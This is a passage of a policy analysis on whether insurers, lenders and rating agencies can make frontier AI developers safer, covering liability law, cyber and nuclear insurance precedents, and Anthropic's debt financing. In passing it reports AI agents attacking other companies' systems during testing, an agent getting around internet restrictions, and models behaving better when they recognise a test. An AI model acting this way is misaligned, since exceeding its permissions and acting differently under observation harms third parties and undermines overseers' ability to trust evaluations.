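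Directors also seldom lose these lawsuits. Under Delaware's Caremark rule, as Mondaq's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains, directors are liable for poor oversight only if they utterly failed to set up a reporting system or consciously failed to monitor it. The court in the Caremark case required "a sustained or systematic failure". The White House agreement would help directors show that they had a reporting system, but an auditor's warning that they had read and ignored would be strong evidence of a conscious failure.

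Sacks's idea is therefore plausible in a narrow set of cases, and no insurer is known to have used it against an AI developer. It could also backfire, because directors who can lose their insurance over a written warning have a reason to want fewer written warnings. They could hire a lenient auditor or give the auditor a narrow question, and the agreement allows both. The threat would work better if someone outside the company decided what the auditors examined.

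### Are smaller developers more exposed?

The insurance on sale is much more useful to a smaller developer. Suppose a start-up has $200 million in the bank and loses a lawsuit for $240 million. Without insurance, it goes bankrupt. A $50 million policy, worth less than seven hours of Anthropic's revenue, would keep it solvent with $10 million left if the policy covered the claim.

Customers can also demand more of a start-up than of OpenAI. A hospital that accepts OpenAI's terms because it wants OpenAI's model may have a dozen alternatives to a small company's product, so it can insist that the company prove it is insured. If its insurer refused to renew the policy, the start-up could lose its main customers within a year. Investors who had put in most of the $200 million might insist on the policy too.

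Some small companies would go without insurance. A start-up with $2 million and no large customers has little to protect, and its owners might prefer to spend the premium on engineers and close the company if someone sued. Insurers probably have the most influence over mid-sized companies that have enough money to be worth suing and customers who check for insurance.

Few of those companies are frontier AI developers. Training the most capable models costs billions of dollars, so a company that can afford it can usually pay ordinary claims itself. An insurer's refusal is most likely to hurt companies that build products on other firms' models or train smaller models of their own.

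## Can insurers make developers safer by setting conditions for cover?

Insurers that keep a client can ask for changes at each annual renewal. They have often done this with new technology. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick, and how car insurers later paid for crash-test ratings and lobbied for airbags. Cristian Trout thinks insurers could play a similar part in AI. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, though he finished the research behind the article before he joined.

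### How does an insurer make a client more careful?

Insurance on its own tends to make people less careful, because somebody else pays for their mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. For example, a company might buy $50 million of cover for errors by its AI agent and have a 2% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. Better monitoring would cost $200,000 a year and cut the chance to 1%. An uninsured company would pay for the monitoring, since it would avoid $500,000 of losses a year on average. An insured company whose premium never changes would save nothing by monitoring, and probably wouldn't pay for it.

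An insurer can restore the incentive at several points. Before it sells the policy, it can audit the agent, then refuse cover or require monitoring. It can also charge $1.25 million a year without monitoring and $750,000 with it, which leaves the company $300,000 better off if it monitors the agent. The policy can exclude losses that result from a neglected duty, so if the company switches the monitoring off in June and the agent deletes a customer's records in July, the insurer doesn't pay. Inspections during the year could let the insurer discover the lapse before July. If the company keeps breaking its promises, the insurer can decline to renew, although this is a serious threat only if other insurers would insist on the same terms.

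None of this works unless the insurer knows that monitoring halves the risk and can check that the company is doing it.

### What do insurers test?

Insurers often run simulations to see how frequently an AI system makes mistakes before they sell cover for it, a process Hindustan Times calls a "de facto audit". AIUC, one of several start-ups in this market, has backing from Lloyd's and was co-founded by Rune Kvist, who used to work at Anthropic. According to CSIS, Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and Beazley's underwriters ask clients how they govern AI. AI Central reports that QBE covers fines under the EU's AI Act, but only for clients that can show they follow the Act's governance rules.

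A mortgage-screening tool is well suited to testing because it does one job, and the lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid. Customers use a frontier model for many jobs, such as writing software, answering medical questions and running agents, and criminals use it too. An insurer can simulate some of these uses, but it can't know which ones will produce the large claims.

Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. If a tester holds 10,000 simulated conversations with a chatbot and sees no dangerous answers, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that upper limit, a shop whose chatbot has 5,000 conversations a year could expect one or two dangerous answers a year, while a model that handles 100 million conversations a day could give 30,000 a day.

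The results also go out of date whenever the developer changes the model. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards. The agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that attacked other companies' systems did so during the developers' own testing, so an audit of the finished product would have come too late.

Trout points out that AI is still much easier to test than some other dangerous technologies. Nobody can melt down a nuclear reactor 10,000 times to study the failures, but a team can repeatedly attack a live AI system at little cost. This is a good reason to expect insurers to get better at judging ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that leaks customers' data, though such testing helps less in judging the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

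### Are insurers good private regulators?

Legal scholars were debating whether insurers can make their customers safer before anyone proposed the idea for AI. In 2012 Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators, because both have to estimate how much harm an activity causes and decide which precautions are worth requiring. Unlike a regulator, an insurer loses money when it gets this wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists the kinds of evidence for their view, including private safety codes, audits and research into safer technology.

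Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that insurers often don't do these things. Some underprice risks to win customers, and some encourage clients to tick boxes or hide information. Competition is part of the reason. If one insurer spends $10 million finding out which safeguards work and its clients adopt them, a rival that spent nothing can offer those clients a lower premium.

Even sceptics make an exception for specialist insurers and for mutuals, which their customers own. A mutual that covers a whole industry keeps the benefit of its safety research because it has no rivals that could use it.

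Trout adds that insurance can reduce harm only where companies already take too little care. He thinks this is true of frontier AI developers, at least when it comes to preventing catastrophes. They are racing each other for a huge market, and each pays the full cost of its safety research while its rivals share the benefit. A disaster at one developer would damage all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power, but each would rather leave the others to pay for preventing it. The developer most willing to race ahead may also be the one that most underestimates the danger. He sees much less room for insurers to help with everyday product failures, because customers already punish those by leaving.

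Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, predict that insurers will set premiums by a developer's size and industry and ignore how safe its models are. Insurers could stay solvent this way, but developers would not lower their premiums by spending on safety. Schwarcz and Wolff base the prediction on two decades of cyber insurance.

### Did cyber insurance make companies more secure?

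In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from their claims which security measures worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. Insurers also renewed their policies every year, while a new regulation could take many years.

The cyber insurance market grew, but discounts for good security mostly didn't appear. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, which Schwarcz and Wolff consider a poor substitute for inspection. A company can truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers could have sent technicians to check, but clients and brokers disliked intrusive inspections and could go to a competitor. Most insurers ended up setting premiums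 by revenue and industry. When ransomware attacks surged in 2019 and 2020, insurers were so unprepared that they doubled or tripled many premiums.

Insurers sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, explain that the lawyers insurers provide after an attack may not want investigators to record which safeguards failed, because victims could use the record in court. Leaving it out protects the client from lawsuits and saves the insurer money, but makes future attacks harder to prevent.

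Some evidence from cyber insurance suggests that insurers can improve their clients' security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout says cyber insurers now scan their clients' systems continuously and broadly agree on a few controls they require. CSIS says insurers' requirements did the most to shape corporate cybersecurity, but that the market matured without a good way to verify that clients met them.

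These accounts are compatible if insurers spread a few simple measures that are easy to ask about but did little for security that takes an expert to judge. That seems the most likely reading, but neither side compares insured companies with similar uninsured ones, so it is hard to say how many attacks insurers prevented. AI has fewer simple measures, and experts have not agreed on an equivalent of multi-factor authentication that would make a frontier model safe.

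Trout also notes that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, claims came to only 32.4% of premiums across the industry. This shows that insurers can survive a risk they understand poorly, partly by limiting how much they cover, but not that their clients became safer. His better argument is that even a crude premium rises as a company does more business, which discourages it from deploying a risky product too widely. For this to deter a developer, the premium would have to be large compared with its revenue.

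### Why did insurers do better in nuclear power?

American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants in the 1950s because they couldn't buy affordable insurance against an accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required plant operators to hold insurance and committed the government to covering losses above the insured amount. The Act directed claims to the operator, so victims didn't have to work out which supplier was at fault. It also capped liability at the most insurance the industry could get, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

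Insurers pooled their money to form American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on the compulsory cover. It employs nuclear engineers who inspect each plant, and it charges more if they find problems. Its ratings tend to match the reports of the government's own inspectors. The operators also formed a mutual for some other risks, and its members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, reports that after its warnings were ignored, the institute once took them to a company's board and the government regulator, and that this led to the firing of the chief executive and chief operating officer.

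The insurers also judged the danger fairly well with very little data. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once every 400 years of a reactor's operation. The latest government estimate at the time was once every 20,000 years. A later analysis of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

Trout says that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold, and gives insurers part of the credit. How much they deserve is hard to tell, because the plants also had a regulator that could shut them down. Insurers had been covering plants for two decades when Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and the industry created its institute only after that. Some of the improvement may be due more to alarm over the accident than to insurance.

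Nuclear plants were also easier to supervise than AI developers would be. An inspector can visit a reactor that will stay much the same for years, and electricity companies in different regions had few secrets to keep from one another. Reddy adds that harm is fairly easy to trace back to a failed reactor, but it is harder to prove that a model caused an attack if several people acted between its answer and the damage. The electricity companies also wanted insurance before they would build, so the government had something to offer them in return for meeting conditions, whereas AI developers have gone ahead without insurance.

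### What if the harm exceeds what the developer can pay?

The main argument for making developers buy insurance is that a company has a weak incentive to prevent harm that would cost more than it could pay, which is known as the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a safety measure that costs $300 million a year would halve that chance. The measure would prevent $500 million of harm a year on average, so it is worth its cost to society. But a developer with only $10 billion could lose at most $10 billion, so the measure would save it just $50 million a year on average, and it would do better financially to take the risk.

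| Who bears the loss | Most it can lose | Yearly value of the safety measure | Worth $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| Developer with $10 billion | $10 billion | $50 million | No |
| Developer with $130 billion | $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |
| Either developer, if the law caps its liability at $2 billion | $2 billion | $10 million | No |

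In theory, full insurance would solve the small developer's problem. An insurer that covered the other $90 billion would expect to pay $900 million a year without the safety measure and $450 million with it. If it passed on the saving, the developer would gain $450 million from the lower premium and $50 million from the lower risk to its own money, which is the full $500 million. But the insurer would have to know that the measure works, and nobody sells that much cover. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion across all its policies.

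The $100 billion figure comes from a scenario, not a forecast, in an AIUC report described in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Insurance Business). AIUC gains if companies fear such a disaster, and nothing close to it has happened.

Trout considered whether each developer could pay an unexpected $20 billion, based on its finances in 2025. He thought Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and Anthropic and OpenAI might manage by raising more money. By June 2026 Anthropic had more than $120 billion in cash and short-term investments. For the richest developers, the judgment-proof problem now starts at much larger disasters than when Trout was writing.

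In the table, courts always make the developer pay. If there were only a 50% chance that they would, the safety measure would be worth $250 million to the rich developer, which wouldn't buy it either. Legal uncertainty can therefore weaken the incentive to invest in safety even for a developer with plenty of money.

Some disasters would cost more than any developer or insurer could pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, and proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victims' losses. Suppose that, for every disaster that would leave $400 billion unpaid, the same careless practice causes 1,000 small accidents. A court could add $400 million to the damages for each small accident, so the developer would pay the $400 billion in advance. But the court would have to guess the ratio, and a developer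 could reasonably complain that the guess was arbitrary.

### Should governments make developers buy cover?

A law requiring insurance could do little good if it set the amount too low. Trout imagines a law that makes a wide range of AI companies buy about $100 million of cover, but lets insurers exclude catastrophes and lets companies use their own captive insurers. Google and Microsoft would then insure themselves, and everyone else would buy policies that excluded the worst risks.

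He prefers a law that applies only to the few developers at the frontier. It would require each of them to have at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, from a financially strong insurer that the developer didn't own outright. Insurers told him that they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy's limit for a few hundred million dollars of this cover. He expects that they would refuse to sell more than about $500 million of it.

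If insurers sold a $2 billion policy at an annual premium of 10%, it would cost $200 million a year, a little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue. Halving the premium for safer practices would save the company about half a day's revenue. A premium of that size is unlikely to change how a leading developer trains its models.

The power to refuse cover would matter much more. If the law forbade a developer to operate without cover, an insurer could stop it by refusing, as insurers stopped some coal mines. Tanker owners already face a rule like this, because almost all major oil ports admit only ships with liability insurance. CSIS describes how Iran's oil exports fell sharply after American and European sanctions in 2012 cut off that insurance for tankers carrying its oil, although other sanctions also played a part.

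But Trout doesn't want a lack of insurance to halt AI development. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, and if they didn't, he would have the government make insurers cover them through a joint pool. An insurer that has to accept every developer can't threaten to turn one away. It could still set conditions, but they would have little force unless the law let it suspend cover when a developer broke them. A mutual would also have trouble enforcing conditions, because its members would be a handful of rivals, wary of showing their models to one another and perhaps reluctant to punish a practice they all share.

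The effect of insurance also depends on liability law. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that doesn't expect to pay for harm has little to insure. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covered every frontier developer might therefore prefer to keep the industry's safety standards low, since a higher standard would make more of its clients negligent. Trout recommends strict liability for catastrophes, so that liability would no longer depend on the industry's standards.

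The United States doesn't look likely to pass such a law soon. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American experts to assess 11 kinds of measure. The panel ranked mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising and thought broad federal action unlikely for five to ten years, but it met in early 2025, well before the safety incidents of 2026. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a more optimistic view of what insurers could do. It suggests they could offer AI policies worth billions by 2030 if the industry worked together on standards and incident data.

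### Would a government backstop remove the pressure?

After the September 11 attacks in 2001 cost insurers about $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Lenders often insisted on this insurance, so major building projects stalled until the US government agreed to share the losses. Some industry officials now want a similar backstop for AI, and CSIS recommends that Congress prepare one for catastrophes too large for private insurers.

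CSIS mainly wants to keep a shortage of insurance from slowing the adoption of AI. But that shortage is part of the pressure that insurers could put on developers, and a backstop would reduce that pressure. If the government also capped developers' liability, as it did for nuclear plants, developers would have even less incentive to prevent a disaster. In the table, a $2 billion cap cuts the value of the safety measure to the rich developer from $500 million to $10 million. Without the cap, that developer would have bought the measure even if it had no insurance.

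A government backstop doesn't have to cap the developer's liability. The government could pay the victims quickly and then recover the money from the developer, up to everything the developer owns. This would protect the public while leaving the developer with as much to lose as before. It would protect the developer's investors less than a cap would, so they would probably lobby for the cap.

The government could also charge for its protection. Trout suggests premiums that rise with each developer's risk, but officials would have to estimate a risk that private insurers could not. A flat fee would be simpler, but Trout regards funds financed this way as the worst arrangement for safety, because a careful company pays the same as a careless one. The American fund for oil spills, for example, gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel.

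AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds as a way to avoid relying on taxpayers. Investors would receive high interest and lose their money if a specified AI disaster happened. They would demand more interest from a developer they considered dangerous, which would give that developer a reason to adopt tougher safety standards. Investors already buy similar bonds for hurricanes using long weather records, but for AI they would depend on the same tests as the insurers.

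## Can lenders discipline frontier AI developers?

Lenders have put far more money behind frontier AI developers than insurers have. Munich Re's largest AI policy pays $50 million, while one deal in October 2026 provided $63 billion to buy chips for Anthropic. Whether this gives lenders any influence depends on how easily developers could replace the money and whether lenders care about the conduct that outsiders want to change.

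### How does Anthropic borrow?

Anthropic published its accounts before it sold shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, so outsiders know more about its borrowing than about OpenAI's. In September Morgan Stanley and other banks gave it a five-year revolving credit facility of $15 billion, up from about $3 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). The interest is a benchmark rate plus a margin that depends on Anthropic's credit rating. The margin is 0.75 percentage points for an A rating and 1.25 points for BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. The banks also hold guarantees and a claim on Anthropic's assets, which they will give up if two of Moody's, S&P and Fitch rate the company investment grade.

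Lenders finance many of Anthropic's chips through separate companies. Investors set up a company that borrows money, buys Google-designed chips from Broadcom and rents them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the loans. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone financed a $35 billion deal of this kind in June 2026. Blackstone, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are providing the $63 billion for the October deal.

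Both deals divide the loans into senior debt and junior debt, and the senior debt is repaid first. Broadcom guarantees most of the senior debt, an arrangement Semafor compares to parents cosigning the lease on a first apartment. In the June deal, Broadcom backed about $30 billion of the debt but not another $4.5 billion or so, according to Forkast. The senior debt paid 5.75% interest and the junior debt 8.5%, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating as Wall Street Prepares $60 Billion*. In October, Broadcom guaranteed more than $42 billion, while repayment of a further $18 billion of junior debt depended on Anthropic's rent. Blackstone's funds bought half of that junior debt at a yield above 10%, according to CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO*.

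If Anthropic stops paying rent in the October deal and the chips sell for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will cover the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), a summary of a Fortune article. Suppose $60 billion is outstanding and the chips sell for $20 billion. Broadcom would pay $23.5 billion, bringing the total to $43.5 billion. The senior lenders would recover their $42 billion, and the junior lenders would get about $1.5 billion of their $18 billion. Senior lenders therefore have more reason to study Broadcom's finances than Anthropic's conduct.

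Anthropic can also borrow from its suppliers. It can pay up to $42 billion of its chip rent in promissory notes to Broadcom, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. Including this arrangement, Anthropic can issue another $77 billion of notes to Broadcom, Amazon and Google, which those companies could convert into shares.

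The share sale brought in $107.3 billion, more than the two chip deals combined. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares to the public at $83 each and another $26 billion privately, according to Hindustan Times (2026). Existing shareholders planned to sell some of their own shares in the public offering, so part of the money may have gone to them.

| Source of money | Amount | Yearly cost | What can change the terms |
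|---|---|---|---|
| Bank credit facility | $15 billion | Benchmark plus 0.75 to 1.25 points, if Anthropic is investment grade | Credit rating |
| Junior debt, June chip deal | About $4.5 billion | 8.5% | New lenders' view of Anthropic's credit |
| Junior debt, October chip deal | $18 billion | Above 10% | New lenders' view of Anthropic's credit |
| Notes to Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | 9%, or 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions | Revenue |
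| November share sale | $107.3 billion | No interest or repayment | Nothing, once Anthropic has sold the shares |

### How do the other developers raise money?

SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $86 billion in a share sale in June 2026 and went to the bond market 10 days later. The Business Times puts the bond sale at $25 billion, while GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* puts it at $20 billion. All three main rating agencies rated SpaceX investment grade even though it was losing money. The company had $94 billion in cash against $66 billion of liabilities, and its satellite business gives lenders something to rely on besides AI. Even so, the bonds fell in price as soon as trading began.

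SpaceX also earns money from a rival, Anthropic, which has agreed to pay it about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). SpaceX's lenders therefore rely partly on Anthropic's ability to pay.

Less is public about OpenAI, which has postponed its share sale until 2027 and so has not had to publish accounts like Anthropic's. In October 2024 it obtained a $4 billion revolving credit facility with an option to add $2 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Snags $2.5 Billion Credit Line as AI Demand Rises*. GlobalCapital says both companies have taken on large obligations that accountants may not classify as debt.

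Google planned in 2026 to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Google and Meta could repay loans from their advertising profits even if their AI models earned nothing. A bank that objected to either company's AI work would probably have to stop lending to the whole company. The bank would then lose a valuable client, and the AI work would still have plenty of money. Lenders have more potential influence over Anthropic and OpenAI, because nearly everything they earn comes from their models.

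### How much would a higher interest rate matter?

If Anthropic drew its whole $15 billion facility, it would pay half a percentage point more in interest with a BBB- rating than with an A rating, or $75 million a year. That is about 0.1% of its spending commitments for the next 12 months, which come to nearly $70 billion. Nearly all of Anthropic's spending commitments are for computing, data centres and electricity. It pays no margin if it doesn't draw on the facility.

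The junior debt is more expensive. At 10%, the $18 billion from October costs at least $1.8 billion a year. It would have cost $1.04 billion at the 5.75% that senior lenders accepted in June, so Anthropic pays about $765 million more a year to borrow on its own credit, or about 1% of the coming year's commitments. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about $5.2 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026.

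Ratings may have a greater effect by limiting how much Anthropic can borrow. Insurers and pension funds often have rules against buying bonds rated below investment grade (junk bonds). The American market for investment-grade corporate bonds is worth about $8.6 trillion, compared with about $1.7 trillion for junk bonds, according to NDTV Profit. A $200 billion bond sale by Anthropic would add about 2% to the investment-grade market or about 12% to the junk market. Junk investors might not buy that much debt from one company at any reasonable interest rate.

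Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller rival of the three main agencies, rated Anthropic BB+ in June 2026, one notch below investment grade. In November several bond-fund managers told the Wall Street Journal they expected the main agencies to rate it BB+ or BB. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the company hopes to become investment grade. This gives rating agencies some influence over what Anthropic does, so it matters which factors they assess.

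### What do lenders count as a risk?

When KBRA rated Anthropic, it saw figures for revenue and adjusted operating income and some internal forecasts. These were not enough to build a full financial model, so it scored the company on a set of risks instead. In July KBRA (2026) listed what matters in lending against AI chips, including how reliable the rent is, how quickly the chips become outdated, how easily the lender could rent them to someone else, and whether the borrower will need to refinance. KBRA (2026) names construction first among the risks of a $14 billion data centre in Michigan that Oracle is leasing.

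Bond investors have similar worries about Anthropic. By November 2026 its spending commitments had reached about $900 billion, with some running until 2045. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told Bloomberg that Anthropic had enough cash for an investment-grade rating, but that rating agencies would also consider when its payments fall due, its short history, and its circular deals with suppliers. In a circular deal, a supplier helps a customer pay for the supplier's own products, as Broadcom does when it guarantees loans to buy its chips. Investors also dislike that Anthropic has no other business to fall back on.

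None of these accounts mentions a safety incident, a training pause or a model the developer has to withdraw. The reported terms of the $15 billion facility are also purely financial. KBRA gave the junior debt in the October deal the same BB+ rating and positive outlook as in June, although AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other companies' systems in the meantime.

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that unexpected abilities in a model could lead to safety incidents or force the company to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to look for safety incidents in Anthropic's disclosures and to ask whether stronger safeguards could slow its releases.

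Lenders probably pay less attention because they receive the same interest however well a company does, so they care mainly about whether it can repay them. A withdrawn model could wipe out a year's growth and hurt the share price without putting the loan at risk. An incident would matter more if it led to a huge court judgment or a government ban on selling the model. Many loan agreements treat a large unpaid judgment as a default, so lenders could act on such a judgment without a clause about AI safety, but only after the damage had happened.

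Lenders have no reason to charge more for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate. In his commentary on the prospectus, thezvi jokes that Anthropic might kill everyone, "but in that case the stock and the bond perform identically". Lenders can charge for the risk that Anthropic goes bankrupt, because the extra interest compensates them as a group for their losses.

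Lenders could include safety conditions in their loan terms. If the banks behind the $15 billion facility cut the margin by 0.1 points whenever an independent auditor approved Anthropic's safety controls, the discount would be worth at most $15 million a year, about what the company has committed to spend every two hours. Barring Anthropic from drawing on the facility without the auditor's approval would be tougher, but it would matter only if Anthropic needed the money.

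### Would Anthropic feel a refusal?

Anthropic doesn't need its banks in the near future. On September 30 it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit lines, or about $132 billion without the $15 billion facility. The share sale increased the lower figure to as much as $239 billion. That would cover the nearly $70 billion due over the next year and leave up to about $169 billion.

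Anthropic is more likely to need outside money later. About $447.5 billion of its commitments fall due by the end of 2030. After $70 billion in the first year, they average about $120 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67 billion a year. Anthropic has warned that it may have to seek more financing "sooner than expected", according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Lenders would do it more harm by refusing to finance chips and data centres that nobody has paid for yet than by closing an existing credit line.

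If a bank refused, Anthropic would have several alternatives. Private lenders such as Blackstone already supply much of the riskiest financing, and suppliers have agreed to accept notes. Anthropic could also have used about a sixth of the proceeds from its share sale to pay for all $18 billion of junior debt in the October deal. Its new shareholders can't easily impose conditions either, because a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026).

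Broadcom would be harder to replace than any bank. Its guarantees cover about $72 billion of debt across the two deals. If lenders had to rely on Anthropic's own credit instead and charged 2.75 percentage points more, the gap between junior and senior debt in June, the extra interest would be about $2 billion a year. Some lenders wouldn't lend at all. But Broadcom makes money when Anthropic rents more chips. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Fortune that Broadcom needs such arrangements to compete with Nvidia, which also helps some of its customers borrow.

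Lenders could also put pressure on Anthropic through the companies that supply its computing. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $86 billion with Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips. If banks refused to lend to Nscale, Anthropic might not get all the computing it expects. Chip suppliers can reduce this pressure by guaranteeing the loans, as Nvidia and Broadcom have done for tens of billions of dollars in loans to cloud companies that serve AI developers.

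### Why would a bank refuse?

Banks that stopped lending to coal mostly gave up interest, but a bank that refused to lend to Anthropic could also have lost its place in one of the largest share sales in history. Companies usually arrange the loan before telling banks their roles in the share sale, and banks that lend more tend to get better roles. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Citigroup had leading roles in both Anthropic's credit facility and its share sale, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is close to finalizing a $15B pre-IPO credit facility* (2026). Anthropic asked each of the top lenders for about $1.25 billion, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Anthropic据报将敲定150亿美元上市前信贷额度*.

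A bank that commits to lend Anthropic $1.25 billion at a margin of 1.25 percentage points earns $15.6 million a year before its own costs, and only if Anthropic draws the money. If the banks that sold the shares to the public charged 1% of the $81.3 billion, a bank with a tenth of that business would earn about $81 million, more than five years of margin on the loan. The 1% is an assumption, but it illustrates why banks competed to lend. Anthropic originally sought about $10 billion in loans and got $15 billion.

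GlobalCapital cites a Financial Times report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying the rating agencies to rate Anthropic and OpenAI investment grade once the companies went public. Higher ratings would make their bonds easier to sell, which would bring the banks more fees.

Anthropic has already held its share sale, so banks now have less to lose by refusing to lend to it, although they will still want to sell its bonds. OpenAI has not yet held its share sale. A bank would probably give up such business on principle only if keeping it would seriously damage the bank's reputation. Even if several banks did so, a company as large as Anthropic or OpenAI would probably still find credit, as large companies mostly did after the coal policies and Operation Choke Point.

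Rating agencies could influence many lenders at once, without anyone having to persuade each bank. Bond funds and pension funds already follow their ratings, so if two of the main agencies treated weak safety controls as a reason to keep Anthropic at BB+, just below investment grade, many large investors would stay away automatically. GlobalCapital has raised the question of how the agencies will apply their environmental and social standards to AI companies. But a rating is an opinion about the chance of default, so an agency would have to argue that poor safety makes default more likely. That would be easier after an incident had cost a developer tens of billions of dollars.

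### Does debt make it harder to slow down?

Lenders and suppliers may already be pushing Anthropic in the opposite direction from what safety campaigners would want. Customers mostly pay Anthropic for what they use, while Anthropic must make many of its infrastructure payments whether or not it uses the computing capacity. The company warns that slower growth could strain its finances and make it more likely to default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit.

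Anthropic spent about 58% of its $16.8 billion third-quarter revenue, or $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure. Its adjusted operating profit was about 11% of revenue, or $1.8 billion. If it had found a dangerous flaw in a model that brought in 30% of its revenue and withdrawn that model for the whole quarter, it would have lost $5 billion of revenue. If it could also have cut its computing bill by 30%, it would have saved $2.9 billion and come close to breaking even. With a fixed bill, it would have had an operating loss of about $3.2 billion. A company with $239 billion can survive that, but the fixed bill gives it a stronger reason to hope the flaw isn't serious.

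Some of Anthropic's financing also penalises slow growth. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions agreed with Broadcom, the interest rate on new notes rises from 9% to 13%. On $42 billion of notes, that would cost an extra $1.68 billion a year, more than 22 times the $75 million difference between the best and worst investment-grade margins on the bank facility. Broadcom could also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, so $42 billion of debt would become about $49 billion of shares. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and Google and the chipmaker AMD tie some of their money to Anthropic renting or installing their equipment. The public versions of these contracts omit many of the targets, but all the conditions reward Anthropic for selling more or using more chips.

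Debt is only one reason developers keep releasing models. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. A developer with no debt would still face that competition, and its shareholders would still want growth. Anthropic told investors that it won't slow frontier development on its own, according to thezvi, although in June it said that the world should have the option of a pause.

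The payments are also less rigid than the totals suggest. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that SpaceX, in its prospectus, described an earlier version of its contract with Anthropic, at $1.25 billion a month, as one that either side could cancel. Anthropic can also use chips intended for training to serve customers, if it has enough of them.

The training pauses of 2026 partly test whether debt prevents developers from slowing down. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In September it reportedly paused more work after another agent got around its internet restrictions (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also reportedly cancelled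 a release planned for October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

Large obligations evidently didn't stop either company from pausing. OpenAI's cancelled release is the best evidence that debt doesn't force developers to release everything they build. But the pauses were short, and customers could keep using and paying for the existing models. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that developers released new models in the same months that their chief executives called for a slowdown.

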